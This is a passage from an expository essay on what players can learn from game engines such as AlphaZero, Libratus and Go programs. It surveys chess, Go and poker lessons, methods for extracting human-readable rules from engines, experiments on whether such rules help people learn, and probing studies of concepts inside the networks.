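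Nielsen also describes a training game in which AlphaZero, as Black, gave up a pawn on move 10, an idea Carlsen later used against Wesley So. DeepMind had started the game from a fixed position after Black's ninth move. According to Nielsen, AlphaZero rated that position poorly for Black, and the sacrifice was the best option left. A reader who had only the moves would not know this, and might take the sacrifice as a sign that AlphaZero valued mobility and time above a pawn.

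### The pawn on h6

The best-known rule that players have drawn from these games is to advance the rook's pawn, the pawn on the edge of the board, to h6 against a king that has castled on that side. Players traditionally advanced this pawn towards a castled king to trade it off and open the edge file for a rook. AlphaZero often pushed White's h-pawn past the point where it could be traded and left it on h6.

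Suppose Black's king is on g8, with pawns on f7, g6 and h7 and a bishop on g7. If a white pawn reaches h6, it attacks the bishop, which has to move, and then keeps the king off g7. If the bishop retreats to h8, the king can't use that square either. Black can try to make room by moving the f-pawn, but this opens a diagonal towards the king, and Nielsen notes that White often has a deadly check along it. Sadler (2021), in *A model Grunfeld for White*, adds that the pawn on h6 fixes Black's pawn on h7, which becomes a weakness in the endgame. Playing h6 can work even without queens on the board, as in one test game where AlphaZero played it on move 19, after the queens had come off, and won.

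The rule may reflect a broader principle. Nielsen reports that *Game Changer* includes statistics suggesting that AlphaZero valued king mobility, the number of squares a king can move to, more highly than traditional engines did. The late-game statistics are weak evidence, because AlphaZero usually won and a checkmated king has no squares to move to. But the same preference appeared in the opening, where that explanation doesn't apply. If the preference is real, h6 is one of several ways to take squares from the enemy king, and the g-pawn's advance in the endgame that surprised Sadler was another.

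The push to h6 does not always work. If Black's g-pawn is still on g7, it can capture a pawn that lands on h6. Black can also stop the advance early by playing ...h5, which weakens g5, or ...h6, which gives White's bishop a target. In Sadler's model game, between the engines Komodo and Igel, Black played ...h6. Komodo never got its own pawn to h6, but it captured Black's pawn there and eventually won. Pushing to h6 also means that White's pawn can no longer open the h-file by trading on g6.

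Strong defenders often survive this plan. Sadler ran games between Stockfish and Leela in the same opening, and in one of them Stockfish, as White, played h6 on move 25. Its rook captured the fixed pawn on h7 ten moves later, as the rule suggests, but Leela still drew. Carlsen also failed to win with the plan against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in Stavanger in 2019. He reached a textbook version of it by move 15, with Black's bishop stuck on h8. Nielsen calls Black's position strategically lost despite the extra pawn, but Mamedyarov drew in 46 moves.

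Two months earlier, Mamedyarov could have used the idea as Black against Carlsen by pushing a pawn to h3, the mirror image of h6. Nielsen thinks AlphaZero would probably have done so. Stockfish first rated the push as bad, but then rated it and quite a few other moves as equal. That makes the push playable but doesn't show that it was better than the traditional plan. Nielsen admits that it would be bold to claim that h6 and h3 are better in general. The idea was still in use in 2025. Lichess' *Shankland's AlphaZero Attack in the London System* describes a game from that year in which the American grandmaster Sam Shankland had his h-pawn deep in the enemy position by move 10.

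Strong players have imitated h6, which makes it more than a curiosity but doesn't show whether it is a general principle or a fashion. Finding out would require a transfer test on many positions in which Black has castled and White can play h6. Engines would compare h6 with White's best alternative in each position, which could be the trade on g6. If h6 were best only when Black's bishop was still on g7, for example, the rule should include that condition.

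The test should also include positions where a pawn on h6 has not helped. Press and Golubev use what they call nearby negatives when they test motifs. To make one, they follow a line that keeps an advantage, replace one later move with a weaker one that gives up the advantage, and keep the resulting position. The new position looks much like the good ones, so a motif that is equally common in both can't be the reason for the advantage. Stockfish's drawn game against Leela suggests that a pawn on h6 would sometimes fail such a test.

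AlphaZero's published games were mostly against one version of Stockfish, so h6 might have exploited a weakness in that program's evaluation. A test with newer engines would remove this worry, but Lc0 is a rebuilt AlphaZero and Stockfish trains on Lc0's evaluations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separately developed programs. Sadler's later book, *The Silicon Road to Chess Improvement*, takes its lessons mainly from the games of many engines in a computer chess competition.

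### Corners in Go

Go players often start by placing a stone four lines in from both edges of a corner. The opponent can then invade at the point three lines in from each edge. The invader usually secures a small territory in the corner, while the other player gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Teachers used to recommend waiting to invade, because early in the game such a wall can influence a large part of the board. Later versions of AlphaGo invaded early, and players concluded that the corner was worth more, and the wall less, than they had thought.

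This version of the rule leaves out how AlphaGo often continued after the invasion. In the sequence people had learned, the invader then exchanged moves on the second line, which strengthened the opponent's wall. AlphaGo often skipped this exchange. A player who copied the early invasion but finished the corner the old way would still give the opponent the strong wall that teachers had warned about. KataGo and other engines that learned by self-play also invade early, which supports the early invasion itself. Whether it is right in a given game still depends on the surrounding stones, because the opponent's wall can be very valuable when it works with their other stones nearby.

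AlphaGo Zero's developers could watch its openings change during training. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver recalls that over 40 days it discovered the standard corner sequences people play. It later dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. The rediscoveries are good evidence for the old sequences, since AlphaGo Zero was never trained on human games. Its later choices are harder to interpret. A program that always picks the move it rates highest will abandon a sequence for a very small improvement, so its choices alone don't show whether the old sequences lose games or are almost as good. Backgammon players could measure the difference between slotting and splitting, and Go players can roughly compare sequences by looking at an engine's estimated chances of winning after each one.

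Move 37 also changed a rule. The advice was to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, and one good shoulder hit on the fifth is enough to refute it. Silver says players now regard the fifth-line version as reasonable. They still have to judge when to play it, which they can't learn from a single game.

### Bet sizes in poker

Libratus unsettled professional poker players with the size of its bets. In no-limit poker, players may bet up to everything they have on the table. Noam Brown, whose recollections Dharna and colleagues also include, says that people would bet between 25 and 100 dollars into a pot of 100, or perhaps 150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. Strong players had avoided overbets, which are bets larger than the pot, because they associated them with bad players who went all in for no reason. After the 2017 match, the professionals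 said they would use overbets more, and Brown reports that overbets have become much more popular at high stakes.

His version of the lesson has conditions: overbets work in the right spots and with the right balance of hands. A simplified case shows what balance means. Suppose that a player bets an amount B into a pot of P, holding either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and that the opponent's hand beats only the worthless ones. By calling, the opponent risks B to win P + B. Calling therefore breaks even when the share of bluffs among the bets is

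B / (P + 2B)

| Bet into a pot of 100 | Share of bluffs at which calling breaks even | Bluffs for every 100 unbeatable hands |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 33 |
| 100 | 33% | 50 |
| 150 | 37.5% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 49.8% | 99 |

At the break-even share of bluffs, the bettor wins an amount equal to the pot on average, whether the opponent calls or folds. Bigger bets allow more bluffs, so the bettor can win that amount with more hands. This also helps explain why Libratus's opponents sometimes spent five minutes on a decision. Calling and folding are worth the same at the break-even share, so thinking longer can't lead to a better choice. The bad players whom the professionals remembered also made big bets, but without the right share of bluffs.

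The calculation depends on the strong hands being unbeatable. If the opponent might hold something better, a huge bet will make most weaker hands fold, while the better ones call. "Bet more than the pot" is therefore a poor rule unless it includes the situation where it applies.

Poker players considered it a mistake to call a bet in one round and then open the betting in the next, before the previous bettor could act. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, did this far more often than professionals did. But its play also confirmed the old advice that most players should not enter a hand by only matching the compulsory opening bet.

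Many poker players now study with solvers. A player enters the cards on the table, the hands each player might hold, the money left and the bet sizes allowed. The solver then adjusts both players' strategies until neither could gain much by changing. This makes rules easy to test. Suppose a player believes that overbets belong where the opponent can't hold the strongest hands. The player can change one card on the table so that the opponent could hold them, run the solver again and see whether the overbets disappear.

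The results still depend on which bet sizes the user includes. A solver limited to bets of half the pot or the full pot will never recommend an overbet. If players had set up their solvers with the bet sizes common in 2016, they could have run thousands of situations without finding the overbets that Libratus made.

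## Can a short set of rules reproduce strong play?

People who study engine games write their rules by hand, but a computer can also write them. Researchers treat the engine as an oracle, using its answers without examining how it reaches them. They collect many positions and record the engine's move in each, or the result of the game that followed. They then choose a type of model that a person could read, such as a formula with a few weights or a list of if-then rules. A program fits the model to the recorded moves or results, and the researchers test it on new positions.

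Researchers choose which features of a position the rules can mention, and the fitting program searches for rules within those limits. If the program can only count pieces, it can't find a rule about whether a king is in danger.

### Piece values

Beginners learn that a knight or a bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, derived such values from AlphaZero's games, both for normal chess and for nine versions with altered rules. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on each version and had it play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. They then forecast the result of a game from the pieces on the board alone:

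g = tanh(w₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅)

Each d is the difference between the two sides' numbers of one kind of piece (pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens), and the function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The fitting program picks the weights w that minimize the average of (z − g)², where z is the actual result. The first term of AlphaZero's training formula is the same squared error, but with a deep network in place of the six weights. Dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's gives its value in pawns.

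| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns may advance two squares at any time | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The values for normal chess are close to the ones people already used, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. This agreement supports both the old values and the method. In the last row, where pawns can move sideways, the pawn's value has changed more than those of the other pieces. The queen, for example, is worth 3.3 knights, close to the 3.1 of normal chess. A player using the normal values in this variant would refuse to give up a knight for two pawns, a trade that AlphaZero often made. Piece values that apply across the positions of one game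 can therefore fail in a closely related game.

The formula adds up the values of individual pieces, so it can't include the bonus that players usually give for having both bishops. It also ignores where the pieces stand. A pawn one step from becoming a queen counts the same as any other, and in the game where AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row, the formula would have put it four pawns behind. A longer formula could add terms for king safety or mobility, and researchers have fitted such formulas to AlphaZero's value output.

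The weights also measure how often an extra piece goes together with winning, which is not quite the same as what the piece contributes, because a player who is winning for some other reason tends to gain material too. Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating the values as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are longer than human games and don't cover the same variety of positions.

### Decision trees

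A decision tree can take circumstances into account. It is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds a move or a verdict. A program builds the tree from the top by trying every available question, keeping the one that best separates positions with different moves or verdicts, and repeating this within each of the two resulting groups.

Researchers used ID3, Ross Quinlan's early program for building decision trees, to sort positions from chess endings by how many moves the win would take. They chose the board features carefully and had the correct answer for every position. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the resulting trees were still so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them. A later project limited each definition to about seven clauses, the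 supposed capacity of short-term memory, but it learned optimal play only for wins at most one move away.

The algorithm VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) presented in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, turns a whole policy into a tree. Fitting a tree to the oracle's own games has a flaw. Sooner or later the tree makes a mistake and reaches positions that the oracle would have avoided, and it has no training for those. An older algorithm, DAGGER, deals with this by letting the tree play, recording what the oracle would have done in each position the tree reached, and fitting a new tree to all the data so far. VIPER adds a weight for each position s:

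weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the oracle's estimated result if it plays its own move, and Q(s, a) is its estimated result after move a. The weight is large where the worst move is much worse than the oracle's, and close to zero where all moves are about equally good. A small tree therefore uses its few questions on positions where the choice of move affects the result.

Bastani and his co-authors tested this on Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A score of 21 means winning every point.

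| Score in Pong | Nodes in VIPER's tree | Nodes in DAGGER's tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Each node in a tree is either a question or a leaf. With VIPER, gaining the last point makes the tree six times as large. Tree size also varies widely across other tasks. One question is enough to balance a pole on a moving cart, but a tree that controls a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes to earn 96% of the network's reward.

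Bastani and colleagues succeeded in producing trees that a computer could check. For a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that never missed a ball in its test games. A solver that covers every possible case then found a ball, starting near the edge of the screen, for which the paddle wavers and may miss. The original network handled that ball, so the copying had introduced the fault. The researchers added one question to the tree and proved that the new version never loses, which no number of test games could have shown.

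The trees are less useful to a human player. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't carry out the computations in a deep tree themselves. The trees for Pong also use the paddle's jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes, which nobody can read off a screen. The trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER doesn't get the best possible performance from trees of a given size.

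### Rules for betting

In poker, the same approach has produced rules short enough to remember. *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2016) uses a very small version of the game. Two players each put 50 cents into the pot and get one card from a deck numbered 1 to 10. The first player has 3 dollars left and may bet any multiple of 10 cents, and the second may call or fold. Each player's odds of getting each card vary from game to game, to represent what earlier betting would have revealed.

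Ganzfried and Yusuf solved 100,000 such games for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. They fitted trees to 64,000 of the solutions and tested them on another 16,000. The error fell steadily as the trees grew from 3 levels to 20, but the number of nodes rose exponentially. From a tree of four levels, which has at most 16 leaves, they read off two rules:

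- If your hand beats between 20% and 80% of the hands the opponent may hold, check (bet nothing) or make a tiny bet.
- If your hand beats 95% of them, and at least 10% of them are strong, bet everything.

The paper's exact solutions for a few simple deals also offer a test of the rules. When all cards are equally likely, the first rule, which covers cards 3 to 8, does well. In equilibrium the player checks with 3 to 6, bets 10 cents with a 7 and bets 30 cents with an 8. The second rule does badly, because under it a player with the 10 bets 3 dollars, while the equilibrium bet is 1.80. In another deal the first player holds either the 10 or the 1, and the opponent always holds a middling card. The second rule doesn't apply, because the opponent never has a strong hand, yet in equilibrium the player does bet everything with the 10. The random deals behind the tree are seldom this regular, so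 the rule may do better on average.

In that second deal, the equilibrium also bets everything three-quarters of the time when it holds the 1. Bluffs then make up 3/7 of the bets, which is the break-even share for a bet of three times the pot. A tree that gives one bet size for each hand can't represent this mixture. Ganzfried and Yusuf note that an opponent can exploit a player whose bet sizes reveal the strength of the hand. They measured a kind of fidelity, how far the tree's bets were from the equilibrium's, but not how much money someone following the rules would lose.

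*Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) tests how much one extra feature improves a common rule for deciding how often to call. Many strong players call just often enough that the opponent can't profit from bluffing with a worthless hand. If the opponent bets b into a pot of P and gets called with probability α, the bluff earns (1 − α)P − αb on average. This is zero when α = P/(P + b), or 50% for a bet the size of the pot. The paper compares this α with the equilibrium calling frequency in 100,000 small random games for each of three bet sizes. It then adds what players call range advantage (R), which is the chance that the bettor holds the better hand, with a tie counting as half. The errors below are square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper.

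| How often to call | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| α | 9.3 |
| α with the best-fitting weights | 8.2 |
| α and R with the best-fitting weights | 5.5 |
| α − (R − ½)/2, but never more than α | 5.7 |
| Quadratic formula in α and R, with six weights | 3.8 |

Adjusting the weights on the old idea gained about one point, and adding the new idea gained almost three more. The fourth formula is simple enough to use at the table. The player calls one percentage point less often for every two points by which the bettor's chances exceed 50%. Against a pot-sized bet from someone with a range advantage of 70%, that means calling 40% of the time instead of 50%. The rule breaks down when the bettor is certain to win, because the player still calls a quarter of the time. Ganzfried and Chiswick add a clause for such cases: when the bettor's range advantage, R, is above 75%, the player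 calls with frequency 1 − R. Some of the remaining error may not come from the rules, because many of these games have several equilibria and the solver reports only one.

### Chess tactics as logic

The trees above compare numbers with thresholds, but much of chess consists of relations between pieces. Inductive logic programming can express these relations. The program receives examples of a concept, counterexamples, and a vocabulary of relations such as "attacks". It then searches for a rule, written in that vocabulary, that covers the examples and excludes the counterexamples.

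Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, started from seven patterns that an earlier logic program, PAL, had learned. They rewrote each pattern as a tactic, a rule that suggests moves whenever it matches the position. They measured each tactic's coverage on 325,830 positions from online games. For quality they used divergence. The error of a suggested move is the difference between an engine's evaluation of that move and of its own best move, and a tactic that suggests several moves gets

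divergence = average over matching positions of Σᵢ errorᵢ / log₂(1 + i)

The first suggestion counts in full, the second 63% and the third 50%. The two engines were Stockfish 14 and Maia, a network trained to play like humans, in a version that imitates near-beginners. Both looked only one move ahead, as the tactics do. The table shows four of the seven.

| Tactic | Coverage | Divergence by Stockfish | Divergence by Maia |
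|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a piece | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Give check | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork the king and another piece | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Move a piece to open another's line of attack | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

Five of the seven tactics suggest better moves than chance according to Maia's evaluations, and Krishnan and Martens conclude that the tactics resemble a beginner's play. All seven are worse than chance according to Stockfish's evaluations. The comparison is a little unfair to the tactics because the random moves come from all positions, whereas a fork or a check is possible mainly in sharp positions, where a random move would also do more damage. The totals also grow with the number of suggestions. Even so, these results give no evidence that the rules capture strong play. Like the fork rule described earlier, they don't check whether the opponent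 has a good reply.

Krishnan and colleagues' program learned rules directly from beginners' moves. They posted their paper in 2026, but the work seems to date from around 2023. They tested the rules on 100 further moves but did not test whether the rules improve anyone's play, leaving that for later.

### Rules that help people and rules that harm them

Michie, who proposed the human window, also supplied a standard for answering that question. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) summarises three grades of learner that he set out in 1988. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to people, who then do better than if they had studied the same data alone. AlphaZero is a weak learner in this sense, and the programs that produce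 trees and logic rules are strong ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the last grade makes explanation testable by experiment.

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first such experiment with 43 students who knew some logic programming. The students had to predict reactions in an invented chemistry that had the same logical structure as the relation "grandparent". The researchers asked 22 of them to work out the rule from examples. Thirteen tried, and one succeeded. The other 21 in this group averaged 1.76 on a comprehension test, and 5.24 on an equivalent test after reading the rules that a logic program had learned from the same examples. Practice might explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it, because a second group that read the rules without taking the first test scored 4.33.

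Ai and colleagues then tried a game, noughts and crosses, but three trials found no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well. The researchers therefore disguised it as the Island Game, in which a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. A learning program produced separate rules for winning in one, two and three moves. The rules used pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, a player should create two pairs while leaving the opponent none.

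The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online. Half saw explanations based on the rules, and half saw only the positions and the correct answers. The rule for two moves helped (p = 0.028), the rule for one move made no difference, and people who had studied the rule for three moves got worse (p = 0.005). The benefit becomes doubtful after correcting for the three comparisons, but the evidence of harm holds up.

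Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window", which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) links to Michie's cognitive window. A rule does harm if it is too long for people to learn completely, and it helps only if applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem without it. Spotting an immediate win is already easy, so the first rule doesn't help. The third rule has seven clauses, and few participants could describe more than two. The explanation is plausible, but Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on length from the same participants' answers, so its fit to the results is weaker evidence than it seems.

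A more recent trial also supports short explanations. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit. Concise explanations by experts helped learners who were already doing fairly well. Longer explanations, which language models wrote from learned rules, were no more helpful than studying without explanations, even though other language models had rated them highly. Those models gave low ratings to the terse templates that had worked in earlier trials.

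### Brevity, fidelity and vocabulary

Within a fixed vocabulary, a more faithful rule set usually has to be longer. How much longer depends heavily on the vocabulary, as Nim shows. Suppose a decision tree must determine whether the player to move can win with three heaps of up to 7 counters, using only questions about one heap at a time, such as "does the first heap hold more than 3?". The player to move loses in 64 of the 512 positions. Changing the size of one heap always turns a lost position into a won one, so a leaf that contains a lost position must fix all three heap sizes to exclude won positions. Each lost position therefore needs its own leaf, which requires 64 leaves for the lost positions alone, or 256 with heaps of up to 15 counters. If the tree can also test whether the binary sum is zero, two leaves are enough for heaps of any size.

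Anyone who tried only the first vocabulary would conclude that Nim has no short rule. Range advantage is a milder example from poker, and the chess experts who couldn't follow ID3's trees may have had the same problem. Failing to find short rules is therefore only weak evidence that a game has none. This also applies to the chess tactics, which used a small vocabulary and looked only one move ahead.

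A rule's vocabulary can also obscure the work needed to apply it. "Play a winning move" is a perfect rule for every game that can be won, but nobody can use it because it gives no way to find the move. An earlier program learned very compact rules for noughts and crosses without the concept of a pair. Its rule for winning in two moves is to find a move after which the opponent can't win immediately and every reply leaves the player an immediate win. Applying this rule requires a small search through the opponent's replies. The version with pairs is worth teaching because a player can apply it by looking at the board instead.

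Ganzfried (2021), in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games*, proposes a formal measure of the trade-off between short rules and strong play. A family of games is (d, w, ε)-implementable if some list of at most d strategies, each with at most w conditions, comes within ε of the best result in every game of the family. The loss ε can measure how much worse a player does in the game, so the definition can test more than agreement with an engine. But a condition can use any function, so a list could count as short even if its conditions took hours to work out.

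Some of the tradeoff between short rules and strong play must still come from the game itself, because there are far more possible games than short sets of rules. Nobody knows how large that part is in chess, since finding out would require trying every idea a person could learn to apply quickly.

People supplied the most useful ideas in these studies, including pairs and range advantage. A logic program can also invent a relation to shorten a rule. Muggleton and colleagues tested whether this helps readers by giving 78 students rules for four family relations, with or without an invented helper relation equivalent to "parent". The helper relation helped only with great-grandparent, where it shortened the rule most, and the effect was marginal (p = 0.09). Students who correctly named a relation did better on all four, though some may have found the name because they already understood the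 rule.

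## Do the networks contain the concepts that human players use?

A rule can match an engine's moves without resembling anything the engine computes, so researchers have to look at the engine's activations to find out whether it uses a concept such as king safety. AlphaZero is an especially good subject because it learned without human games. If it still represents king safety, the concept probably reflects something about chess and not just the way people talk about it.

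### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a simple model trained to read a concept from a network's activations. Researchers first label a large set of positions for the concept, typically with a short program that checks each board. They run the positions through the network and record the activations of one layer. Then they fit a linear model that predicts the label from those activations, and test it on positions they held back. For a yes-or-no concept the model is

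g(z) = σ(w·z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here z is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that make g(z) match the labels most closely, usually with a penalty on large weights so that the probe relies on few activations.

Suppose the concept is having both bishops and the layer has only three activations. With invented numbers, fitting might produce the weights 4, 0 and 4 and the constant −6. Four held-out positions could then come out like this:

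| Activations | w·z + b | Probability | Probe's answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.83 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.0, 0.7, 0.1 | −1.6 | 0.17 | No | No |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 | −2.4 | 0.08 | No | No |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.40 | No | Yes |

The probe is right three times out of four, compared with two out of four for guessing. For a concept that takes a range of values, such as mobility, researchers leave out σ and report r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe predicts. A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that always outputs the average has an r² of 0.

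A probe can score highly even when the network contributes little. For example, AlphaZero's input includes a grid that marks every bishop, so a linear model could detect the bishop pair by adding up that grid. Researchers therefore fit the same kind of probe to a control, such as the raw input or the activations of an untrained network. Only the gain over the control reflects what training added. Many researchers also keep the probe simple, because a powerful one could learn to compute the concept itself.

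### What AlphaZero learned, and when

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero's network for 93 concepts from the handwritten evaluation of Stockfish 8 and 116 that they programmed themselves, including forks, pins and passed pawns. They took positions from human games and used up to 100,000 to fit each probe. The network has 20 layers of 16,384 activations each. The researchers fitted a new probe for each concept in each layer at many points in a training run of a million steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. They plotted the scores for each concept against training time and layer in a "what-when-where plot".

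Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish 8's total score for a position. After 64,000 training steps, probes on the tenth layer predicted it with an r² above 0.75. Many other concepts also became predictable from about 32,000 steps, with the best probe scores in the first half of the network. For most of these concepts, probes scored low on the raw input and on the untrained network, so the higher scores came from training. A second training run gave very similar plots.

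Probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, and their accuracy rose through to the last layers. The network itself must therefore look ahead a little before any search begins. Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance were easiest to read in early layers and much harder in later ones. The network may drop this information after using it, or it may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, weren't readable in any layer.

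McGrath and colleagues examined the probe's most extreme errors in predicting Stockfish's score. In all 12 cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out, but AlphaZero's network apparently has to account for it. Stockfish's score was therefore a poor guide to what the network should have computed in these positions.

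To see how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's evaluations, the researchers predicted its value output from six of Stockfish's scores, using the same kind of formula that Tomašev and colleagues used to derive piece values. In the journal version, published in 2022 under the same title, material had a detectable weight after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility had one only after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially from 32,000. In a separate fit on piece counts alone, the pieces reached roughly their familiar values after 128,000 steps. The two versions of the study differ on when space, the number of safe central squares behind a player's lines, becomes important. It appears late in the first version, but together with material in the second, which covers three training runs. Material's early place is therefore well supported, but the rest of the order is less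 certain.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. Each pairing played 100 games.

| Training steps | Later version's wins | Later version's losses | Main improvement, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | 100 | 0 | A solid grasp of material |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | 79 | 1 | King safety in unbalanced positions |
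| 64,000 and 128,000 | 52 | 8 | Knowing which attacks will succeed |

Kramnik wrote his assessment before he saw the other results, so its agreement with the fitted weights provides some independent support for them. He also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term planning, and chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones to test this. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Over the next stage, it gained 152 and 123, respectively. The differences are in the direction he expected, but they are small compared with the gains in both kinds of opening.

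### Openings differ between training runs

AlphaZero's openings changed quickly between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, soon after it learned the value of material. At first its network gave all 20 possible first moves similar probabilities. By the end of training, its choice was about as varied as a choice among seven equally likely moves. Human players' first moves, in contrast, became more varied over time. In the earliest recorded games White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, but by the end of the twentieth century top players' choices were about as varied as a choice among four equally likely moves. The two histories aren't fully comparable, since AlphaZero's includes its time as a beginner and the human one consists mostly of games by experts.

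The Ruy Lopez, an old and very common opening, shows how much can depend on a single training run. On move 3 Black can choose the Berlin Defence, which brings out a knight, or the traditional advance of the a-pawn. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik used it successfully at the highest level, and many now rate the two moves as equal. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times:

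| Training run | Berlin Defence | Advance of the a-pawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Someone who studied only the second network would have concluded that the Berlin is clearly best. Nielsen observed that AlphaZero often played it, but this too may reflect the preference of one network, in which case it is weak evidence about chess. But the concept plots barely changed when the researchers retrained the network, so material and king safety are much better candidates for knowledge about the game than a strong preference for one opening move.

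### Stockfish, Hex and Go

Stockfish allows an unusually direct comparison because for several years it contained both its handwritten evaluation and a neural network. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, tried to predict the network's score from the 13 main handwritten concepts. They report that a weighted sum of these concepts explained less than half of the variation in the score. The contributions they list for the individual concepts add up to about three quarters, so the exact share is unclear, but either figure leaves a good deal of the variation unexplained.

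King safety contributed 0.086 to explaining the handwritten evaluation and only 0.019 to explaining the network's. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who was better, and the network's evaluations of attacks were more realistic. The handwritten formula often exaggerated the danger of a rook or queen that could immediately attack the king. A probe for king safety tests for a particular formula, so the low figure does not show that the network neglects the king. A network that assesses king safety better may match the formula less well.

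Patterns in Hex are easier to define. Two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In a pattern called a bridge, two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them, so if the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other and complete the connection. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an AlphaZero-style program for nine patterns. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved all the information but destroyed the shapes. Most patterns were easier to read from the real boards than from the rearranged ones.

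They also built positions in which the program would lose unless it used the pattern correctly. By the end of training, the program could use all the patterns that help a player connect. Its play improved before the probes' accuracy did, which suggests that the search found the right moves first and training then built the knowledge into the network.

The program did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. Filling one wastes a move, yet the trained program did so in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest it had no incentive to avoid a wasted move when the outcome would be the same. "Never fill a dead cell" is sound advice for a human player, but someone who looked for principles only in this network might miss it.

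For Go, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from 458,182 comments that volunteer reviewers had written on 9,524 games. They trained probes to predict from a position whether its comment would contain a given Go term. A probe's score is how often it ranks a position whose comment contains the term above one whose comment doesn't, so chance is 0.5. They tested ELF OpenGo, which learned by self-play, and a network trained to imitate human moves.

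| Target of the probe | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|
| "Pincer" (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Ko" (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Cut" (a move that separates two groups) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Average for 30 Go terms | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Average for patterns that a program detected on the board | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The average for Go terms is low partly because reviewers often don't comment on what both players can already see. Go terms were still easier to predict than ordinary words overall, but there were exceptions. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than "ko", presumably because reviewers use it in particular kinds of position. A high score for a word is therefore not enough to show that the networks have the corresponding concept.

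The two networks' scores were also almost perfectly correlated (0.97), although the imitation network played only as well as a good amateur. The presence of familiar concepts therefore can't explain what makes a network superhuman.

### Shuffled starting positions

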